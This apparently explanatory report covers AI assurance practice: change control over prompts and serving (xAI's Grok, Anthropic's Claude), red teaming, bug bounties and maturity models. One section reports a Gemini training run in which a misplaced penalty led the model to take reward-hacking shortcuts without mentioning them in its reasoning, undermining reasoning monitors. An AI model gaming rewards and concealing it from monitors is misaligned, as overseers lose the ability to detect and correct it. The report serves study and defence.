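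The company also plans to decide in advance which teams must respond and who has the authority to stop a run. An internal team noticed the agents' activity in late May, but the company's incident response plan had no protocol for misaligned behaviour, a gap that better software would not have fixed. The new protocol is meant to cover sightings by employees as well as automatic alerts.

### Testing the whole chain

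A company can plant harmless imitations of bad events, without warning the people on call, and count how many lead to the right response. This measures the combined effect of recording, detection and response, including any tendency for them to fail together, so the company doesn't have to estimate a rate for each step and multiply. If its true success rate is 41%, it should expect about eight correct responses to 20 planted events. If all 20 get the right response, it can be 95% confident that its true rate is at least 86%, provided that the imitations resemble real events and the trials are independent.

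OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work, and tripwires that raise an alert if an agent touches a decoy, such as a fake password that no legitimate job would use. A regular probe would probably have exposed the fault at Equifax within days, because a simulated attack sent through an encrypted connection would have produced no alert.

Planted events can't measure coverage on their own, however, because a company can plant them only in workloads it knows about. OpenAI could not have planted one in the checkpoint it overlooked until 29 July. To find such workloads, someone has to check an independent record, such as computing bills or network traffic, for jobs missing from the inventory.

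## Documentation and change control as the link between tested and deployed systems

A company that has found all its workloads still needs to know whether the systems in them are the ones it tested. The product's name isn't enough to establish this, because a product like Claude or Grok combines a model's weights with a system prompt (the company's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message), serving infrastructure (the hardware and software that run the model and return its answers), and usually tools and safety filters. A test result describes one combination of these parts, and it applies to customers only if they get the same combination or if someone can explain why the differences don't matter.

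### What has to match

| Part | Example of a change | Earlier results now in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Another round of training | Nearly all of them |
| System prompt | A new instruction about a political topic | Tests of bias, honesty and refusals |
| Tools | An agent can now send email | Tests of how much harm the agent could do |
| Safety filters | A higher threshold for blocking a request | Red teaming for misuse |
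| Serving infrastructure | A move to different chips | Any result that depends on the quality of the answers |

After a company changes a system, the earlier test result is still true of the old version, but the company has lost its reason for applying that result to the new one.

A small unrecorded change can greatly reduce confidence in a test result. Suppose a test has shown that a model answers a certain kind of request dangerously at a rate *r* of 1 in 10,000. Later, a share *q* = 1% of those requests goes to a version that somebody altered without recording the change. The overall rate could now be as high as (1 − *q*)*r* + *q*, or about 1 in 100. The altered version is very unlikely to answer dangerously every time, but the company needs to know what changed before it can say so. The old result almost certainly holds if a record shows that somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the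 prompt, but it probably doesn't if somebody switched off a filter.

Repeating every test after every change is unrealistic. If a full evaluation takes two weeks and the company changes something each week, it will replace each version before it finishes testing it. Companies have to choose which tests each change needs, which they can only do for changes they know about.

### An unreviewed prompt at xAI

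At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to questions on various subjects. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes and admitted that someone had bypassed it.

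X users, not xAI's own checks, revealed the problem. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that the company blamed an employee but did not disclose who it was or how they did it. Grok described what its prompt contained, but chatbots can make up such descriptions, so its account could not replace a record.

The statement mentions no change to the weights, so a test of the underlying model without that prompt would have given the same result on 13 May and on 14 May. Any earlier test of how Grok handled politics on X, however, stopped applying when the prompt changed overnight. Outsiders also had difficulty telling which answers the change had affected. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that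 xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. If xAI had logged the prompt version with each answer, it could have settled that question quickly.

xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, so an employee could still bypass the review three months after a first warning. A change log is only as complete as the access control behind it. If people can edit the live prompt directly, the log lists the changes that people chose to submit.

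The company promised further checks on employees and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication lets outsiders see the approved changes. But editing the live prompt directly doesn't change the published copy, so publication reveals such an edit only if someone keeps comparing the two. A short program could do this every minute.

### Faults in serving Claude

Three infrastructure faults made Claude worse in August 2025 without anyone at Anthropic intending it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms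 and that the trouble at first looked like normal variation.

Users began reporting poor answers in August and early September. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, so its own evaluations evidently gave it little warning. One fault affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September, according to a company notice that Willison (2025) quoted. Anthropic was still working out the extent of the fault on 12 September, when it added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

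A decent evaluation can miss a fault like this. If a healthy server gets 80% of test questions right, a faulty one gets 60%, and 5% of requests reach the faulty one, the overall score falls by one point, to 79%. On a test of 2,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.9 points, so the drop looks like noise. But if a log shows which server handled each question, the company can compare about 100 answers from the faulty server with 1,900 from the others. The gap between them is 20 points, and chance alone would typically move it by about five.

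Faults of this kind could also make a model look less dangerous than it is. A developer that discovers such a fault can't tell which tests to repeat unless it knows which servers handled them.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company traced six weeks of complaints to three unrelated product changes, one of which reduced the model's reasoning effort. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model's weights had not changed, and neither had the API that other companies' software uses to access it. An outsider who tested Claude through the API during those weeks would not have found these problems.

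This time Anthropic could identify more clearly which systems were affected. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected, and names v2.1.116 as the release by which all three problems had been fixed. Customers could check their version to see whether the complaints still applied. Better records narrowed the search and made the repair checkable, though it still took complaints to start the investigation.

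### Google's misplaced penalty

A change can also happen during training, before a product exists. Developers often penalise a model for reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

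Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

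Together, these figures imply that for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were roughly 126 at the end. Those the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. These counts are rough because the 26% increase is in signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases. Still, a developer who judged progress by the model's vocabulary would have believed that the problem had more than halved when it had grown.

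No one had checked whether the penalty could affect the reasoning. Google measured the effect by comparing the existing run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the training signal. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first, though it is only one comparison. Google could make it only because it knew which setting each run used. A version's record should therefore include how the developer trained it as well as a label for the finished weights.

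This run mainly weakened evidence about monitors that read a model's reasoning. If a monitor can catch only the shortcuts a model mentions, the largest share it could catch fell from 89% to 64% during the run. A developer that tested the monitor at the start and quoted the result at the end would have had false assurance, even though the monitor itself hadn't changed. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it didn't undermine results for the Gemini models that people use.

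### What agent developers publish

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a company publishes to judge whether the tested system matches the deployed product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and checks for eight kinds of safety information about each, such as guardrails, isolation and any outside testing.

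| Kind of agent | Agents | Safety items with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card (a developer's published account of a system and its tests) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Almost all 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which often have published reports of their own. But as Staufer and colleagues point out, much of an agent's risky behaviour comes from its planning, tools and memory, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Nine agents let the customer choose among models from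 different providers, so the customer can end up using a combination that neither the agent's developer nor the model's developer has tested.

Even a published claim of testing may contain little that readers can check. HubSpot's documentation for its Breeze agents reports a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but gives neither the method nor the results. A reader can't tell what the testers attacked or whether customers still use the version that was tested.

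The Index measures disclosure, and some developers may have thorough unpublished records. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments about only four of the 30 agents. *The AI Agent Index*, the earlier edition by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), also found limited safety information, but it used broader criteria for including agents, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure is improving. The counts are good evidence that outsiders can rarely connect a test to a deployed agent, but much weaker evidence about whether the developers can.

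### When the paperwork is the problem

More disclosure would not necessarily help, because a document can create false assurance. The best-known example is the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, which was lost over Afghanistan in September 2006 to a fire that broke out after it had refuelled in the air. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000.

In *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry he led, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*). The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, even though design flaws that contributed to the loss dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case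 became a box-ticking exercise.

In at least one respect, this was worse than having no safety case, because an organisation without one knows it still has to look for hazards. The RAF's finished safety case gave it a reason to stop looking. The time and money spent on the document did not show how good it was. Measuring safety by counting published system cards is likely to have the same problem.

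Haddon-Cave still believed that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Hindsight may have made him too confident, since an investigator who knows about a fire can see which hazard mattered. He proposed a shorter document called a Risk Case, which the organisation would write in-house, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

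A safety case, like an access log, is evidence of safety only if it would have been different for an unsafe system. The Nimrod safety case started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, so it would probably have been much the same for any aircraft with a long record of successful flights.

### Keeping a record tied to the system

A useful record starts by identifying the exact version of the system. For the parts stored as files, a developer can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can hash the weights, the system prompt, the list of tools, the filter settings and the serving software, combine the hashes into one identifier, and attach it to every test result and every logged answer. This takes little work if the developer does it before the test.

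The record also has to stay current. Whenever the identifier changes, someone repeats the affected tests or writes down why the old results still apply. A reviewer can then challenge that reason. A developer that keeps old versions can also run tests on them that did not exist when it released them. Cheng notes that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, nobody knew how well it could control what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this came later.

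Hashes alone would not have been enough for Claude in 2025, because a request sent to the wrong server can reach a model whose files are all in order. Someone also has to check the record against the running system. One method is to send a fixed set of questions to every group of servers at regular intervals and compare the answers with those from the tested version. The answers will vary a little even on healthy servers, so the developer has to establish the normal range first.

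A deployer that rents a model has to trust the provider's version name to identify the weights, but it can hash its own prompt and tools. It can also send the model a fixed set of questions, which gives it some chance of noticing a change at the provider before its customers do.

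## Red teaming and bug bounties in organisations that cannot yet fix what is found

Suppose a company hires a red team to attack its customer-service agent, and a tester gets the agent to email one customer's order history to another. The company now knows the agent has at least one serious flaw, and anyone who doubts this can try the attack again. If the testers had found nothing in two weeks, the company would know only that those testers had failed to break that version in that time.

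*What is a penetration test?* (lesley2224, 2023), an article from a British regional cyber-security centre, says that a clean result from a well-planned test can give confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time, but gives no such confidence about components the testers didn't attack.

A clean red-team result is also weaker evidence of safety at a badly run organisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team finds a serious flaw in 90% of the systems that have one. If 20% of systems at well-run organisations have such a flaw, a clean report lowers the chance of one to 2.4%. If 80% of systems at badly run organisations have one, a clean report from the same red team still leaves a 29% chance.

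Hiring a second team gives a rough idea of how much the first one missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first team found two-thirds of the flaws the second team found, so it may have found about two-thirds of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

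### What has to happen after a finding

Finding the leak of the order history reduces risk only if the company acts on it. Staff need to know which version of the agent the tester attacked and which tools it had. Someone must own the agent and have the authority to change it. That person needs a saved prompt and transcript to reproduce the fault, and a repair process that gets a fix into the live product. Someone then has to repeat the attack to check that the fix works. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, list similar steps and add that the fix must not cause new problems. They argue that without these steps red teaming is merely "a performative exercise".

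Retesting an AI system takes more effort than retesting ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts in a row will fail even if nobody has fixed anything. An organisation would need 59 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 5%.

Some AI flaws have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of images altered to fool a classifier. Researchers have studied these for over a decade and made little progress in defending against them. Ordinary computing has a few such problems too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The usual response is to block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and put other defences around the weak component.

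For the customer-service agent, this could mean accepting that a clever message will sometimes mislead the model, and using access control to let the agent read only the records of the customer it is serving. A company that can't restrict the agent's permissions may have no good response to the finding except to switch the agent off, so access control is a prerequisite for acting on this kind of result.

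### What security specialists say about order

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to use penetration tests to gain assurance in their process for managing vulnerabilities, "not as a primary method for identifying vulnerabilities", according to Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*. The advice compares the test to a financial audit, in which outside auditors check that a finance team is properly tracking its daily spending. An organisation with no process for finding and fixing flaws has nothing for such a test to check, like a company that has kept no accounts.

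But NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* calls the same kind of test "a great way of finding vulnerabilities" and compares it to a visit to the doctor. People don't need to be healthy to have their blood pressure measured. The comparisons suit different purposes, and only the one with an audit implies that an organisation needs to have much in place before it is tested.

Other British guidance gives practical reasons for starting with internal work. Jisc's *Penetration testing* recommends that organisations use their own tools and skills to improve their security before they bring in outsiders, because they will get better value from the test. This is sensible, since an expert who spends days reporting missing updates has less time for anything harder. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's advice to teams that build public services, tells them to test frequently while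 they build, so that testing and repair develop together. It also tells them to bring in a third party before the service uses real user data, partly to check that their internal testing is good enough.

Under EU law, whether a financial firm must undergo security testing can depend partly on its maturity. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate likely attackers and target live systems without telling most of the firm's staff. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers the largest banks and certain other major institutions by default. Authorities can release firms from the requirement after "an overall assessment of their ICT risk profile and maturity", among other considerations. The criteria include how well a firm can monitor its systems, detect events in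 real time and respond to them.

The regulation doesn't specify whether low maturity makes a test more or less appropriate. An authority might excuse a weak firm because the test could crash live systems or expose data, and the firm might not cope. It might equally decide that a weak firm needs testing most if it matters to the financial system. The provision shows that lawmakers consider maturity relevant, but it doesn't establish that a firm should have the basics in place before it is tested.

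### Bug bounties and the repair queue

Katie Moussouris gives the most explicit advice on order. She helped Microsoft and the Pentagon create their first bug bounties, which are offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. In O'Reilly's *Katie Moussouris on procuring and processing bug reports*, she said a bounty could be useful to an organisation that already has a good grasp of its known flaws and a process for dealing with them, but "I typically don't think it's a good way to start". Companies that simply raise their payments may receive many reports of the same easy bug.

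Moussouris (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, set out a sequence based on two international standards she co-wrote. She said every organisation should first meet ISO 30111, which covers how to investigate and fix flaws internally. ISO 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders, and she said not everyone was ready for it. Commercial bounty platforms do not replace either standard. Moussouris has a financial interest in this advice because she runs Luta Security, which sells help with this work. But she is also criticising a practice that made her name, which gives her some credibility.

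A bounty can reduce the number of flaws a security team fixes. Suppose the team has 100 hours a week, needs one hour to assess a report and four to fix a flaw, and assesses everything before it fixes anything. With 20 reports a week, it fixes all 20 flaws. With 60 reports, it spends 60 hours assessing them and has time to fix only ten. With 100 reports, it fixes none. The team could leave some reports unread, but it might then miss the worst flaws.

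The people who sent the unread reports would still know about the flaws. In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Moussouris says a company usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, often in return for silence. Someone who finds the same flaw later gets nothing and has more reason to publish it. She also says her company often sees "a big pile of unfixed bugs", including at well-funded public companies, so a company that can afford a bounty isn't necessarily ready for one. An internal red team carries less risk of disclosure because its findings can stay inside the company until the flaws are fixed.

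AI has made it much easier to find more flaws than an organisation can fix. Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, the model had found 23,019 possible flaws. The volunteers and companies that maintain 281 projects had received reports of 1,596 of them, and 97 of those had been patched, or about 6%. The final share will probably be higher, because the count was taken only weeks after the model's April release. Maintainers may also reasonably decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. During the same period, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox. An organisation with an established repair process can evidently handle many findings, although Mozilla also has more staff than most open-source projects.

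The Pentagon's first bounty is a partial counterexample to Moussouris's sequence. By her account, outside researchers had no legal way to report flaws to the Pentagon until the bounty began. The programme produced 138 reports in 21 days, and she believed that the Pentagon fixed all of them within six weeks. It paid $75,000, or about $540 per flaw. The Pentagon's usual contractors cost more than $1 million a year and typically reported two or three flaws a month, or at least $27,000 per flaw. This comparison overstates the bounty's advantage because it leaves out the cost of running the programme and fixing the flaws. Still, the Pentagon invited outside researchers before it had a permanent channel for their reports, and the results were good. It had the capacity to make the repairs, and the programme's short duration limited the backlog.

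### Applying the advice to AI

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the habits of cyber red teams, because attackers don't care whether they get in through the model or the software around it. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported preparing the engagement, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the cyber papers reported attacking an AI component. The gap is large, though published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do privately.

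One good habit is to use automated tools to deal with simple flaws before looking for subtle ones, since real attackers also try the easy routes first. A team that spends a fortnight devising prompts to trick an agent may learn little about its real risk if the agent's administrator password is in a shared spreadsheet. Simple flaws are also cheaper to fix, so an organisation with a small repair budget can fix more of them.

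Sinha and colleagues also recommend building logging, reproducibility and safety controls into the red team's tools. This makes early testing easier to defend, because the testers can give an organisation a good record of the attack even if its own logs are unreliable. The tools can record that the agent sent the email, but without reliable logs of its own, the organisation can't check whether a real attacker had already used the same trick.

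Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming even earlier, before anyone builds the system. At that stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who might misuse the result and what the system must never do. During design, it would check that the plans include monitoring and ways to control the system. These exercises don't require logs, an inventory or a repair process, and they can lead an organisation to adopt basic practices while that is still easy. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI companies for mostly testing what they have already built. Both papers argue from principle and from experience in computer security, and neither measures whether organisations that follow its advice have fewer incidents.

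### The case for an early exercise

An organisation often doesn't know which basics it lacks. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 exercises in which testers imitated attacks on the live systems of important financial firms. The testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms gave administrators too much access or failed to separate their development systems from their live ones. Others had monitoring too poorly tuned to detect the early stages of an attack.

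These firms are regulated, and many presumably have large security departments, yet they still had gaps that the Bank calls "foundational". On average, they had rated their own use of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers) above their targets in all four areas assessed. Using threat intelligence is a separate skill from managing passwords, so the ratings weren't necessarily wrong, but high marks for an advanced practice were evidently a poor guide to the basics. If firms had to prove their basics were sound before a red team could start, some of these firms would probably have thought they qualified.

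An exercise can also help a firm get funding for repairs. The Bank advises firms to involve board members and senior managers in planning exercises, partly because this can secure executive support and resources. A director who has ignored requests for better password storage may be more willing to fund it after reading that a tester used a spreadsheet of passwords to reach the payment system. The Bank doesn't report how often exercises have this effect, how many of the 13 firms had each weakness or how many have since fixed them, so the effect on budgets is plausible but unmeasured.

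If testers keep finding weak passwords and missing updates, an organisation can look for them more cheaply without hiring a red team. The NCSC has asked penetration testers what makes industrial systems harder to attack, and Graham Turner reports that its resulting advice is to prioritise secure design, separated networks, logging and monitoring. Reading such advice costs almost nothing, but a red team adds the exact location of a weakness and a demonstration that is hard to dismiss. That is worth paying for if the organisation doesn't know where to start or can't get its managers to act, but not if the security team already has a long list of known flaws and the test would use up the money for fixing them.

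### Diagnosis and proof

Much of the disagreement about order comes from using the term "red teaming" for two activities. One is diagnosis, which means looking for flaws so that someone can fix them, and the other is proof, which means presenting the results to a customer, regulator or board as evidence that the system is safe.

| | Diagnosis | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The system has these flaws | A certain kind of attacker is unlikely to succeed |
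| Record | The attacks that worked | Every attempt, including the failures |
| Scope | Any part that testers can safely attack | The whole system as customers use it |
| Version | Enough detail to repeat the attack | The exact version, with evidence that it is still in use |
| Testers | Anyone who can find a flaw | People with skills, time and tools like the attacker's |
| Repairs | Capacity to fix at least the worst flaws | Finished repairs that have passed a retest |

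Testing to find weaknesses requires little beyond permission, someone to receive the findings and limits on the harm the test can do, because a successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. Those limits can be demanding when the test involves a capable AI agent, as the hacking evaluations of July 2026 showed. Testing to prove that a system is safe requires far more because it relies on failed attacks, and an attack can fail because the tester was unskilled, the tool broke or the real weakness was out of scope.

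The EU's threat-led tests are designed mainly for diagnosis. The European Commission describes them as a learning experience, and testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further in. This helps them find more flaws in the time available, but it makes the result harder to use as a measure of how likely a real attacker is to get in.

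An organisation with little capacity for repairs can still use red teaming if it keeps the exercise small. It could ask an internal team to attack one system for a week, stop after the third serious flaw, and start again once staff have fixed and retested all three. A bug bounty is harder to limit, because outsiders still know about the flaws they have found after the offer ends. If the internal team finds nothing in its week, the organisation has a reason to look elsewhere for problems, but it should not yet show the result to customers.

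## What maturity models claim about order, and how the claim has been tested

Moussouris's advice to build a repair process before offering a bounty concerns the order of two practices. Maturity models set an order for dozens, and usually require an organisation to finish one level before it works on the next. Managers have used these models for about fifty years, so there is some evidence on whether the order is right, though most of it comes from ordinary software and computing departments.

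### Nolan's stages

Richard Nolan published an early and influential stage model of computing in 1973. He had studied three firms in which spending on computers grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and he treated the bends in the resulting S-shaped curve as boundaries between four stages. In the first stage, a firm brings in computers for basic needs. In the second, their use spreads and costs climb. In the third, senior managers impose budgets, standards and central planning. In the fourth, they relax these controls enough for the firm to benefit from its computers without runaway costs.

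Nolan first called this a hypothesis. A year later he and a co-author turned it into advice for managers, and by 1979 he was calling it an "empirically supported theory", according to King and Kraemer's *Evolution and organizational information systems* (1984). By then one of its main predictions had failed, because spending on computers had kept rising instead of levelling off. Nolan attributed the rise to new technology and added two more stages. King and Kraemer objected that he had rewritten the premises to fit a new conclusion.

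Other researchers had little success in confirming the model. Computing budgets in California's local governments tended to grow in a straight line. A study of 273 organisations failed to confirm Nolan's prediction that mature departments would manage their data more formally. King and Kraemer's own study of 56 cities in ten countries found that the cities with the most "mature" policies also had the worst problems with computing, whereas a manager who adopted those policies because of the model would have expected fewer problems. The policies didn't necessarily cause the problems, since a city in trouble has more reason to adopt strict controls.

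*A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (Benbasat and colleagues, 1984) summarised seven studies and concluded that they cast considerable doubt on the model. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) quotes one of its findings, that the signs of maturity "do not reliably move together". This is a problem for stage models in general, because a department whose planning improves while its users' skills decline has moved up on one measure and down on another, so it doesn't fit any single stage.

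### Humphrey's five levels

A second stage model appeared in the 1980s, independently of Nolan's. The US Department of Defense was buying more and more software and wanted a way to judge contractors. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) proposed five levels of maturity, building on earlier work at IBM. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed these into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), set out in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993).

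| Level | What the organisation has | Examples of practices introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Few defined processes; success depends on individuals | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Basic management of each project | Planning, cost tracking, change control |
| 3. Defined | A standard process for the whole organisation | Training, peer review |
| 4. Managed | Numerical measures of work and quality | Quality targets, statistical control |
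| 5. Optimizing | Continuous improvement based on those measures | Defect prevention, trials of new technology |

The practices above level 1 fall into 18 areas. To earn a level, an organisation has to satisfy every area at that level and the levels below it. A company that satisfies all 18 areas except change control is therefore at level 1.

El Emam and Goldenson identify two reasons the model's developers gave for this order. The first is a developmental claim, that successful software organisations had historically improved in this way. The second is a logical claim, that the early practices are foundations for the later ones.

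There was little historical evidence that organisations move through the levels in order. Humphrey wrote that he had chosen the levels to represent the "actual historical phases" through which organisations improve. Early trials that he reported, on some 35 projects in ten organisations, indicated that the levels described the organisations' current state reasonably well. But an organisation can fit level 2 without having come from level 1 or being on its way to level 3. There was even less historical evidence for levels 4 and 5. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged that they had defined these levels largely by analogy with other industries, and that very few organisations had reached them.

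The logical argument for the order was better. Humphrey warned that "if change is not controlled, orderly testing is impossible", because the software keeps changing while people are testing it. Developers of AI models face the same difficulty when a product's prompt or weights change after an evaluation. Humphrey also argued that an organisation has to define its work before it can measure it usefully. He found that productivity, measured in lines of code per month of work, could vary more than a hundredfold depending on which lines and which people an organisation counted. Two teams that count differently can't usefully compare their figures, however carefully they collected them.

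Paulk and colleagues also argued that a team will drop good engineering practices as a deadline approaches if its managers set unrealistic schedules. They concluded that processes without a foundation fail "under stress", when people need them most. OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests in July 2026 may be an example, though there is no public evidence about what pressure its staff were under.

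Yet Paulk and colleagues also wrote that organisations can profit from practices above their level. A level 1 company may benefit from peer reviews (level 3) or from trying out new technologies (level 5). They still called skipping levels "counterproductive", because the advanced practices can't reach their full potential without the foundations. Together, these statements make a weaker claim than people often take from the model, since a practice can be worth adopting now even if it would achieve more later. Whether to wait depends on how much it would achieve now, what it costs, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

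A company that followed the levels strictly could also wait years before making measurement its main focus, because that comes only after level 3. Paulk and colleagues estimated that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years and that each later step usually takes about two. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a developer on this schedule would release many of them before it began measuring seriously. The CMM isn't quite that strict, because it includes some measurement at the lower levels too.

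### How to look for an order in data

Suppose six AI companies report which of four practices they have. The companies and their answers here are invented.

| Company | Logging | Access control | Evaluation | Red teaming | Total | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
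| E | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| F | Yes | No | No | No | 1 | 0 |

The columns run from the most common practice to the least common. If the practices formed a perfect Guttman scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, you could tell which practices a company had from its total alone. A total of two would always mean logging and access control. Company D breaks the pattern because it has evaluation without access control. Two of its answers differ from the prediction, so the company counts as two errors.

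The coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the proportion of answers that are errors. Here it is 1 − 2/24, or about 0.92. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.90, so these practices would qualify as a scale.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because guessing the more common answer for each practice would get 18 of the 24 answers right, or 75%. Practices that nearly everyone or nearly no one has are easy to predict, so including many of them raises the coefficient.

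The table also shows only which practices each company has now. Company A may have started with red teaming and added logging last, and its row would look the same. The table also doesn't show whether company D had more incidents than company C. A high coefficient means that the practices tend to accumulate in a pattern, but it doesn't show that companies should follow that pattern.

The Rasch model replaces the strict pattern with probabilities. Its formula is

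P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where *P* is the chance that an organisation has a certain practice, θ is how far the organisation has progressed overall, and δ is how difficult the practice is. If θ and δ are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when the organisation is one unit ahead of the practice and to 88% when it is two units ahead, and it falls to 27% when the organisation is one unit behind. Researchers estimate both quantities from the answers, so a "difficult" practice is simply one that few organisations have. It could be technically hard, expensive or merely unfashionable.

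The standard model assumes that, for organisations with the same θ, having one practice doesn't affect the chance of having another. A good fit to this formula is therefore not evidence that the easy practices support the difficult ones, though it is sometimes mistaken for it. For example, an organisation with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of having an easy practice with δ = 0 and a 27% chance of having a difficult one with δ = 2. Its chance of having the difficult practice without the easy one is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%. If the difficult practice required the easy one, this figure would be zero. So a Rasch analysis can rank practices by how common they are, but it's a poor way to find out which ones are prerequisites.

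### What the tests found

Level 2 of the CMM contains 121 practices but doesn't specify the order in which to adopt them. In 1998, two researchers applied Guttman's method to audits of ten small software teams. They found that the practices formed a single path, which roughly matched a cycle that project managers already used: plan the work, do it, check it and act on the results.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a step-by-step guide, but it only tests the order within level 2, not whether level 2 should come before level 3. The sample was also very small. With ten teams, there are only eleven possible adoption counts, from zero to ten, so many of the 121 practices must tie. Auditors had also checked the teams against the CMM, so the teams may already have been following its advice.

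The other main test covered several levels. In *Measuring Software Engineering Evolution*, Dekleva and Drehmer (1997) applied the Rasch model to data on Humphrey's practices from a study of software maintenance. The answers fitted the model, so the practices could be ranked on one scale, but the ranking differed from Humphrey's. Their 1993 conference paper on the analysis, which El Emam and Goldenson review, called the original order "arbitrary" and "unsupported".

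In the new order, the first step was controlling changes to code and requirements, and reviewing designs and code. Humphrey had put change control at level 2 and the reviews at level 3. Formal estimates of cost and schedule, also from level 2, came at the second step. El Emam and Goldenson list the 22 practices in the first five steps with their original levels, so readers can see how far the two orders disagree.

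| Step in the new order | Practices from level 2 | Practices from level 3 | Practices from level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
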